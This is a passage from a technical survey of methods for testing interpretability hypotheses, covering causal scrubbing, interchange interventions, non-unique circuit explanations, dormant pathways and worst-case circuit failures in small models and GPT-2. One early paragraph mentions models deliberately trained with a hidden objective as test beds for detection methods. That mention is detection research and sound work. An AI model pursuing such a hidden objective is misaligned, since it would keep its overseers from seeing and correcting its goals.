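A method that finds every component of a built network will do the same in a trained one only if the two networks have similar mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that they do. For 11 tasks, they ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured accuracy. Under these ablations, the accuracy of their networks matched that of ordinarily trained networks more closely than the accuracy of compiled networks did.

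But the training also discourages some of the mechanisms that make real circuits hard to recover in full. A backup component that repaired the output after a swap would undo the change that the training requires, so the training penalizes self-repair. The simplified indirect object circuit also has no backup or negative name movers, so a search method that recovers all of it could still miss the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show the neuron sharing that complicates the analysis of language models.

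The same limit applies to models that researchers train to have a hidden objective. Finding that objective shows that a method can detect objectives trained in that way, but objectives that arise in other ways might be stored differently.

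## Causal scrubbing

Most of the circuit tests so far check only whether a hypothesis identifies the right components, so a circuit could pass them even if the explanation of what each component computes is wrong. Causal scrubbing tests the choice of components and the explanation together. A claim about what a component computes also implies which differences between inputs the component ignores. For example, if an attention head only detects whether a string opens with "(", replacing its activation on one such string with its activation on another should not hurt the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes every swap the hypothesis permits in the same run and measures whether the model still performs as well.

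### Two graphs and a map

Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as a triple $(G, I, c)$. $G$ is the model's computational graph. $I$ is the interpretation graph, whose nodes compute features that people can understand, such as whether a string opens with "(". The map $c$ assigns each node of $I$ to its own node of $G$, and every arrow in $I$ must also exist in $G$. Under the hypothesis, any node of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant for the behavior.

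Researchers may rewrite $G$ in any form that gives the same output on every input in the dataset. For instance, if they think an activation encodes some quantity, they can split the activation into their estimate of it and an error term, then claim that only the estimate matters.

The map doesn't specify which activation stands for "true" and which for "false". Causal scrubbing tests the weaker claim that if two inputs give the same value at a node of $I$, the matching activations in $G$ are interchangeable, so it can't distinguish the claim that a component checks whether a number is above 3 from the claim that it checks whether the number is 3 or below.

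### The two kinds of swap

In Redwood's example, a model reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. Its components A, B and C all feed into D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, D takes the OR of the two results, and C and the third number don't matter.

One kind of swap exchanges activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. The same is true of D, since the OR is true for both inputs. B's activations can't be swapped, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.

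The other kind replaces whatever is unimportant under the hypothesis. C's activation can come from any input. In the model, A also receives the second and third numbers, so the test replaces those with random values. For B, it replaces the first and third.

### From the output back to the inputs

To make as many swaps as possible, the algorithm starts at the output and works backward, choosing new inputs at every step. One run might go as follows.

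1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), with the label "true".
2. The OR is true for this input, so draw another input for which it is true, say (1, 9, 2). D's activation now has to represent this new input.
3. In (1, 9, 2) the first number is not above 3, so for A draw any input with that property, say (2, 0, 8). The second number is above 3, so for B draw, say, (0, 7, 1). For C, draw any input.
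4. A keeps only the 2 from its input and gets random values for the other two numbers, so it might run on (2, 4, 9). B keeps only the 7 and might run on (8, 7, 5).
5. Compute A, B and C from these inputs, pass the results to D, and score D's output against the label of the reference input.

None of the original numbers remains in its original place, but D should still output "true" if the hypothesis is right. Researchers average the loss over many such runs and convert that average into a percentage of loss recovered.

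Suppose A reads the second number and B the first, but the hypothesis has them reversed. A circuit made of A, B and D would still be perfectly faithful, because an OR gives the same result in either order. Under causal scrubbing, however, A gets a random second number and B a random first number. If the numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 9, each is above 3 with probability 0.6, and D outputs "true" with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84%, whatever the label is, so the hypothesis recovers 0% of the loss.

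Redwood Research proves in an appendix that causal scrubbing chooses inputs with the maximum entropy, meaning as unpredictably as possible, under one condition. Each node of the interpretation must receive each combination of values as often as it would on ordinary data. For example, if both numbers are above 3 on 36% of ordinary inputs, D's counterpart must get two "trues" in 36% of the scrubbed runs. Any other pattern in the data disappears, so even if the first two numbers were usually equal in the data, A and B would usually get different ones.

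Causal scrubbing tests only whether the model's behavior persists after the swaps, and does not use the interpretation graph's output. Interchange interventions can also test whether the model's output changes in the way a hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places these interventions within a general theory of interpretability.

### The parenthesis checker

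Redwood Research first tried the method on its small parenthesis classifier, testing three claims.

Claim 1 is that only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the string opens with "(" and contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening parenthesis. Claim 2 is that the first two heads read their information from a single position, where an earlier head has written the proportion of parentheses that are opening ones. Claim 3 is that the third head relies on a separate check at each position in the string.

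| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls because each added claim permits more swaps, giving any mistake in the claim more chances to disrupt the model's output. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 different inputs in one run, 42 of which go to the head in claim 3. That head checks for a fault anywhere in the string, so one bad swap can make it classify a balanced string as unbalanced. As a hypothetical example, if each of 40 swapped positions had a 1% chance of introducing a false sign of imbalance, about a third of the runs would contain at least one.

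These percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. The intact model has a loss of 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raises it to 4.30, because the model is extremely confident and each confident error adds a lot of loss. About 26% of the strings are balanced. Always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%, without looking at the string, would produce a loss of about 0.57, which is 87% on this scale. The scrubbed models that scored 84% and 72% therefore predict the labels worse than a constant guess. The hypotheses may still describe much of what the model does, since the scrubbed model stays very confident and a few confident errors raise the loss more than constant hedging does. But a score of 72% does not mean that the researchers explained nearly three quarters of the model's ability.

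### Revising the induction hypothesis

The other experiment was on a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. A companion post, *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* (2022), gives the details. Two heads in the second layer perform induction by attending from the second A in AB…A back to B and copying it.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it could attend to. It attends most where the key matches the query and copies a value from there. In the usual account of induction, the query comes from the second A itself and the value from B itself. The key comes from a previous-token head in the first layer, which has recorded at B that the preceding token was A.

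The researchers set 0% at the loss when the two induction heads got their activations from an unrelated text. That loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model. A score therefore measures how much of the induction heads' own contribution is preserved, and it isn't comparable with the percentages for the parenthesis checker, which used a different baseline.

The claims about the value, key and query recovered 90%, 79% and 51% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times.

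| Version | Change | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Query and value from the tokens themselves, key from the previous-token head | 35% |
| Revision 1 | Information may also pass through other first-layer heads, but with attention weights taken from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Revision 2 | Queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Revision 3 | Four first-layer heads run unaltered when computing queries and keys | 91% |
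| Revision 4 | As revision 2, but for queries, three of those four heads count as attending only to the current token | 86% |
| Revision 5 | As revision 4, but the previous-token head's attention for keys may be swapped only between positions of the same type | 89% |

The second revision helped because the model matches more than one token. If the text has the form XAB…XA, a match on both X and A is better evidence that B comes next than a match on A alone. The third and fourth revisions concern heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Since all the copies have the same embedding, these heads produce nearly the same output as they would by attending only to the current token.

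The main post gives 86% as its result, even though revision 3 had reached 91%. Revision 3 scored higher because it left the behavior of four heads unexplained, and the researchers preferred a more specific hypothesis about those heads. Revision 5 recovered some of the difference by distinguishing positions where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or at a full stop.

Except in revision 5, every node in the interpretation just passed on its input, rather than representing a feature such as "the first number is above 3". The experiments therefore mainly tested which information reaches the induction heads and by which route, not what the components compute from it.

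### Scores at different levels of detail

A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one node and no two inputs as equivalent permits no useful swaps and recovers 100%. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis permits swaps that could lower it. If two hypotheses permit equally extensive swaps, the one with the score closer to 100% is more consistent with the model. If one permits more swaps and scores lower, the lower score could mean that it is wrong or just that it is more specific.

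Sometimes we can at least tell which of two hypotheses is more specific. Claims 1 and 2 together permit every swap that claim 1 permits, so the fall from 93% to 88% comes from adding claim 2. But claims 2 and 3 extend claim 1 in different ways, so the difference between 88% and 84% doesn't show which of them is more accurate.

Redwood Research says it generally prefers more specific explanations but doesn't define how much specificity should count. One tentative proposal is to limit how much a hypothesis can reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. Each correlation a hypothesis preserves would count toward the limit, and researchers could compare hypotheses with the same limit.

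### False hypotheses that score well

Swaps can't distinguish features that always occur together, and Redwood Research concedes that confusing two features that usually occur together may barely lower the score. A version of claim 1 that left out the check on the opening parenthesis still recovered 88%, compared with 93% for the correct version. The 88% alone would not have shown that something was missing.

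Leaving out suppressing components, such as the negative name movers, can also inflate a score, as it does in simpler ablation tests. Random sampling can too. Suppose an output contains two noise terms that are always equal, each with a variance of 1, so that their sum has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis lets the test draw the two terms from different inputs, they are no longer correlated and the variance of the sum falls to 2, making the scrubbed model less noisy than the real one. Something like this happened with the parenthesis checker. An early version of claim 3 recovered 77%, and splitting the same activations into parts that were sampled separately raised the score to 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. The researchers didn't regard the improvement as legitimate.

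Redwood Research's appendix uses an invented game to show how far this can go. A model has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both. To maximize its expected score, the model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, so it averages 0.25 points if both modes are equally common.

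One false hypothesis is that the model gives the right answer in hard mode. When the test scrubs a hard input whose answer is 1, it picks a replacement for which the hypothesis predicts 1. Half the time this is another hard input, and the model outputs "I don't know". The other half of the time it is an easy input on which the model guesses 1 and scores 10 points. The average across both modes rises to about 2.6 points, although the model still can't compute the hash. The score rises because the test uses the right answer to choose the replacement.

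*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, by Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues (2023), independently tested the method on small artificial graphs with known mechanisms. In one test, a graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scored all 24 hypotheses about the order. Hypotheses with more incorrect steps scored worse, as they should.

Scheurer and colleagues also built graphs for which a false hypothesis recovered 100%. One graph adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and then mistakenly adds 2, so it is always wrong by 2. The false hypothesis says that the last number doesn't matter. Swapping that number leaves it unchanged half the time, and the error stays at 2. The swap reduces the error to 0 a quarter of the time and increases it to 4 another quarter of the time, so the average error is still 2. This kind of cancellation requires a model that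 makes mistakes, since no swap can improve a perfect score. They recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would have exposed the problem, and report that researchers at Redwood had started doing so.

### Tests that the data or the cost rule out

Causal scrubbing can only use inputs that are in the dataset. Redwood Research's example is a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at 13, 46 and 234. There is probably only one such text on the web. If so, the only permitted replacement is the text itself, so replacing it changes nothing and the hypothesis passes without being tested.

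Features that vary continuously cause the same difficulty. If a head tracks the proportion of open parentheses, its activation when the proportion is 0.50 should be nearly interchangeable with its activation at 0.51, but the algorithm swaps only exact matches. Redwood has experimented with a version in which some swaps are more likely than others, but hasn't settled basic questions such as how to combine two hypotheses.

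Running the test can also take a lot of compute, because the algorithm visits a component once for every path from that component to the output. In an interpretation with ten layers of two nodes each, where every node feeds both nodes in the next layer, there are about a thousand paths from the bottom to the top. With twenty layers there are about a million. In the comments on the main post, Redwood Research acknowledges that the compute required can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation and mentions several efforts to fix this.

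### An adversary who adds detail

In each case of an inflated score, the hypothesis leaves out a correlation that would have lowered it. Redwood Research therefore proposes letting an adversary add to the hypothesis whatever would change the score most. If the hypothesis already covers everything that matters, the additions should make little difference.

Formally, the adversary supplies a second hypothesis, and the test permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. In the hash game, the adversary could add the claim that the model treats easy and hard inputs differently. The test would then replace hard inputs only with other hard inputs, the model would output "I don't know" on all of them, and the average would fall from 2.6 points back to 0.25. The adversary could also require the test to draw the two noise terms from the same input.

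(Redwood describes this as making the hypothesis more specific, which is confusing. The adversary's additions specify more of the correlations in the model, so they permit fewer swaps. The more specific claims about the parenthesis checker permitted more.)

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing suggests a simpler way to think about this. A hypothesis permits many experiments, and the standard algorithm runs the most random one, but it could instead run whichever makes the hypothesis look worst. Scheurer and colleagues reply that this would avoid their main counterexamples, but they suspect that the worst case would show less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

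Neither the original posts nor that discussion reports a trial with an actual adversary. An important obstacle is that researchers can rewrite the model's graph in many equivalent ways. If the adversary's objection depends on a rewriting that is incompatible with the original one, combining the two hypotheses may be impossible. Redwood Research says in its appendix that ARC, the research group behind much of the idea, had worked on essentially this problem for a while without solving it. Redwood also doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. On this view, a better argument might still overturn a hypothesis that passes.

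### Doubts about the numbers

In a comment on the main post, one of its authors wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. By then, their view was "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The comment mentions scores of about 20% and 50%, which are lower than most of the published ones. A score like 95% would have suggested to them that an explanation was basically correct, but they couldn't tell whether explanations with the lower scores were good enough to help make advanced AI safe or too incomplete to be useful. They wanted to judge explanations by what people could do with them.

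Buck Shlegeris, a listed coauthor, later reviewed the work. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behavior someone has explained. But he thought the work had mainly contributed negative results, which Redwood Research took seriously enough to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model. He suspected that other researchers had avoided causal scrubbing partly because it was annoying to implement and partly because it made their explanations look bad, which he thought they deserved.

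He also asked whether a simpler method would have been enough, and guessed that it wouldn't. Scoring a whole explanation with one number requires making all the swaps at once. The induction results support him, since the joint score of 35% would have been hard to predict from the separate scores of 90%, 79% and 51%.

A reply to the review agreed with much of this but pointed to successes on very small models. The commenter had used a similar test on a published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, and the account held up quite well. Other researchers had used such tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges. These successes are consistent with Shlegeris's complaint, which was about larger models, but they suggest that the low scores elsewhere weren't simply due to a test that no explanation could pass.

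Causal scrubbing also inspired the search algorithm ACDC, according to one of ACDC's developers in the comments. ACDC looks for a circuit, while causal scrubbing tests a claim about one. There is little evidence of more recent use. Forum posts and podcasts still linked to the original post in 2025 and January 2026, and Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an undated guide to a software toolkit, lists a causal scrubbing script among its tests.

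## When several explanations pass the same test

Like causal scrubbing, the causal abstraction framework of Geiger and colleagues tests hypotheses by swapping activations between inputs. A hypothesis consists of a high-level algorithm whose variables people can understand and a map from each variable to the activations that supposedly hold its value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

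### A worked example

An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$, stores it in some hidden activation $h$, and then adds $z$.

To test this, researchers take a base input, such as (1, 3, 5), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 6). On the base input, $S$ is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input, $S$ is 9. If we give the algorithm the base input but set $S$ to 9, it outputs 9 + 5, or 14. The researchers then run the network on the base input with $h$ copied from the source run. An output of 14 is evidence that $h$ holds $S$. If $h$ held $y + z$ instead, the network would still add every triple correctly, but the swap would give 1 + 11, or 12.

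Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) = N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $A$ and $N$ are the algorithm's and the network's outputs after the swap, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

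Suppose the three numbers can only be 0 or 1, and $h$ really holds $y + z$. There are 8 possible inputs, so there are 64 pairs. After a swap, the algorithm outputs $x_s + y_s + z_b$ and the network outputs $y_s + z_s + x_b$. These are equal when $x_s - z_s = x_b - z_b$. The difference $x - z$ is 0 on half of the inputs, 1 on a quarter and −1 on a quarter, so the outputs agree on 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 of the pairs, which is 24 out of 64. The hypothesis therefore has an IIA of 37.5%, even though the network gets every sum right.

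Causal scrubbing would test the same hypothesis by replacing $h$ on (1, 3, 5) only with its value on an input where $x + y$ is also 4, such as (2, 2, 8). The output should still be 9. An interchange intervention can use any source input, and researchers compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same replacement. Scrubbing also randomizes whatever the hypothesis treats as unimportant, while an interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network as it was on the base input.

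A variable may share its neurons with other variables. If one neuron holds $S + z$ and another holds $S - z$, swapping either one changes both quantities, but half the sum of the two activations is $S$ and half their difference is $z$. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, the alignment map, to the activations, swap some coordinates of the result, and apply the inverse. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger's group, uses gradient descent to find the linear map whose swaps best reproduce the algorithm's answers.

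### Counting the explanations of a small network

More than one explanation of the same model can have an IIA of 100%. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that reproduced the network's output perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both algorithms had at least one such mapping.

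As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the counts, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

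The largest counts overstate the disagreement, though. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. Two of these differ only in the last neuron. In one reading, that neuron is on whenever an earlier neuron P is off, and in the other it also requires a second neuron Q to be on. P and Q are never both off on a real input, so the two readings predict the same output for every real input. An interchange intervention could turn both off, and the readings would then predict different outputs. The search that started from circuits only checked whether the gates fit ordinary activations, so such interventions might eliminate many of its readings.

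The mappings did pass interchange interventions, but they also include near-duplicates. In the same network, 4 of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed. Two of them, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same formula with "true" and "false" relabeled at the intermediate steps, and their mappings use the same neurons. The other two are a similar pair that only adds a redundant check that A or B is true.

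So I would count two algorithms there, one of them a padded version of the other. The location is still ambiguous, because two different neurons each passed as the place where the network computes "A or B". A researcher who found either one would report a perfect score and have no reason to look for the other. (Goals raise a similar problem, since several reward functions can fit one agent's behavior.)

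### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues mapped variables directly to neurons. With a more flexible alignment map, the test may not exclude anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function in each layer, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

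1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show why this is possible. If the activation still identifies the input, we can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm from that activation. After a swap, the map has to convert a mixture of two inputs back into an activation. Ordinary runs don't produce such mixtures, so we can choose a map that sends each one to an activation that produces the output we want. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

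A map could exist in theory and still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps. The non-linear ones were small invertible neural networks. They tested the maps on the indirect object task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they used has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to") or ABBA. It answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

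Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to acquire the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. A high score from the eight-layer map is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm, because the map scores just as well when the model can't do the task.

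The choice of map also changed conclusions about where a variable is. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, linear maps had much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate comparisons were harder to find there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps.

IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps, since that vector does seem to be identifiable from the network's activations.

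### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping part of an activation can produce the predicted output through a normally dormant pathway.

For example, suppose a network's activation on input $x$ is $(a, b, c) = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2b + c$. The output depends on $b$ but not $a$. Since $b$ is always zero, in practice all the information passes through $c$. A researcher runs the network on a base input of 1, but replaces the sum $a + b$ with its value on a source input of 5, leaving $a - b$ and $c$ unchanged. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if $x$ had been 5.

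The same calculation works for any two inputs, so the hypothesis that the network reads $x$ from $a + b$ has an IIA of 100%. But $c$ never changed, and $b$ is never 2 in an ordinary run. Mean-ablating $a$ and $b$ would reveal the mistake, because the output would stay the same.

Makelov and colleagues don't reject such interventions, and they discuss what further evidence would show that the model actually uses a swapped direction. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in that reply was that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

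In the example, swapping $a + b$ does control the output, which may be enough for someone who wants to steer the model. But the hypothesis doesn't explain the network's ordinary behavior, because it leaves out $c$, the entire mechanism behind it. The objection therefore seems decisive for measuring explanatory coverage, unless researchers rule out dormant pathways separately.

### Ways to narrow the choice

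One response is to limit the complexity of the map. This helps with untrained models, but there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues say that researchers had the same debate about probes and never found a principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

Reporting IIA for maps of several levels of complexity, with an untrained network as the baseline, would still be informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on, so their success reflects something the model learned. But simple maps don't guarantee a single explanation. The XOR networks had several explanations even when each variable corresponded directly to neurons, and the dormant pathway needed only a linear map.

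Another response is to test the map on swaps that it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues did this, and the perfect scores on untrained models come from held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples. Harder tests could use names or sentence forms that never appeared in training, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map would generalize to them. In the XOR networks, however, the researchers had tested every combination of true and false inputs, so no inputs remained to hold out.

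Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one candidate. They think it would help to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. That would bring the test closer to completeness as Wang and colleagues define it, but it would also share the difficulty of checking every omission.

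They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be true. For example, a head-level account and a neuron-level account can describe the same computation. The rival explanations in their study all have the same level of detail, which they deliberately held fixed. But two circuits that share few connections might still be versions of one mechanism when described more coarsely.

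### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou and colleagues tested this possibility in a study of copying in Pythia models. Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to supply the sixth. They drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a control that mixed the bands. They ran the ACDC search three times per condition on each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

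The circuits showed only weak signs of specializing by frequency. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges, as measured by the Jaccard index, than circuits from different bands. But even repeating the search on the same band changed much of the circuit. Circuits were also about as accurate on other bands as on their own.

| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
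|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Most of the heads that carry out induction appeared in all conditions. The circuits therefore seem to share the same general method, "find the earlier match and copy what followed", though many of their individual edges differ. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found circuits with different edges but similar performance.

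Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks because averaging obscures an asymmetry in the largest model. Circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That is plausible, since the asymmetry mostly reversed for subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger.

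Another test added "band-specific" edges to the edges shared by all conditions, and accuracy rose almost as much on other bands as on the original one. However, in every model the reported increase equals the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit, even though the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test may therefore have added every circuit edge not shared by all conditions, including many that other bands' circuits also contain, and those would help on other bands too.

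They also used interchange interventions, swapping activations at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, IIA was at least 94% and barely depended on whether the two prompts came from the same band. But these scores come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. By then the activation may mostly encode the chosen word, in which case two different mechanisms for choosing it could pass equally well.

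A control experiment makes the overall result more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying a token from the prompt or looking up the answer in a memorized table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The same procedure found circuits that overlapped less across rules (0.21) than within a rule (0.79), and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the procedure can detect different mechanisms when they are this distinct, but the researchers don't claim it would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

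It therefore seems reasonable to treat the copying circuits as one mechanism at the level of heads, but any one circuit may still be incomplete. The edges may differ because the search chooses arbitrarily among substitutes, or because the model has several independent routes to the answer. Makou and colleagues consider their evidence consistent with independent routes but not enough to establish them. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, but the model could still have more than one route if the routes share a necessary part, as the name movers and their backups share the S-inhibition heads.

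## Rare inputs, worst cases and proofs

Nearly all of these scores are averages over test inputs, so a circuit can score well and still leave out a component that matters only on rare or untested prompts.

Testing more inputs helps only up to a point. Suppose a hypothesis fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and researchers test $n$ inputs drawn independently. The chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

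$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the model processes a million similar inputs a day, it could still fail up to about 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

The limit also holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the tests. For example, ten thousand tests without a failure on English prompts put no limit on the failure rate for French prompts.

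### The indirect object circuit on longer prompts

Adding three words to a prompt can be enough to take it outside the distribution on which researchers found a circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the indirect object circuit on prompts that add a remark such as "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described, which rules out the repeated name and outputs the other, cannot choose between them. Another variant mentions Mary three times. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" in both cases, though by a smaller margin than on the original prompts.

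| Prompts (200 of each) | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model on the new prompts, although a circuit that followed the algorithm should fail on them. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself, which mean-ablates everything outside the circuit. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names get their input only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original prompts. The ablation therefore removes the signal from the second "Mary", so the circuit can detect only that "John" is repeated, and it suppresses the wrong answer every time. In the whole model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two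 repeated names.

An average over mixed prompts would hide this. With equal numbers of original prompts and prompts that mention Mary twice, the circuit's average logit difference would be 2.92 and the model's 2.80, which gives a faithfulness of 104%. That is closer to 100% than the score on the original prompts alone, even though the circuit's logit difference is too low on one half of the prompts and too high on the other.

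Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits for the new prompts. The circuits they found contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, plus 10 connections for each extra "Mary", and were 77% and 78% faithful. Their conclusion that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well seems fair for the list of heads, but the original algorithm doesn't explain which of two repeated names the model predicts. Word order seems to be part of the explanation. One early head attends mostly to the name that comes first, and when both names appear twice, the model's logit difference is 2.83 if Mary comes first and 1.20 if John does.

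### The inputs where circuit and model differ most

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own template. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested each of three published circuits on all million pairings of 1,000 sampled prompts with 1,000 sampled corrupted prompts. For each pair, they ran the circuit with the activations outside it copied from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. They also tested a million matched pairs, in which the two prompts differed only in the details the original researchers had varied, such as the names.

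| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: worst | Matched pair: mean | Matched pair: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Completing a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the model gives a name a probability close to 1, a divergence of 8.83 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The prompts behind such failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit gives "Jacob" a high probability.

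The indirect object circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The evidence is mixed. Of the ten worst unmatched pairs, four involve a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, and all four kisses come from the same prompt. A breakdown by object supports the romantic pattern but also shows poor results for some other objects. The dataset contains only eight objects, so untested ones could be worse.

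Some of the divergence on unmatched pairs probably comes from the ablation. In the worst pair, the corrupted prompt is "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", and the circuit's top answer is "them", which would be a natural completion of that prompt. Li and Janson would call this spoofing, since the copied activations insert false information. Matching the prompts greatly reduces the average divergence, but the worst cases remain far from the average.

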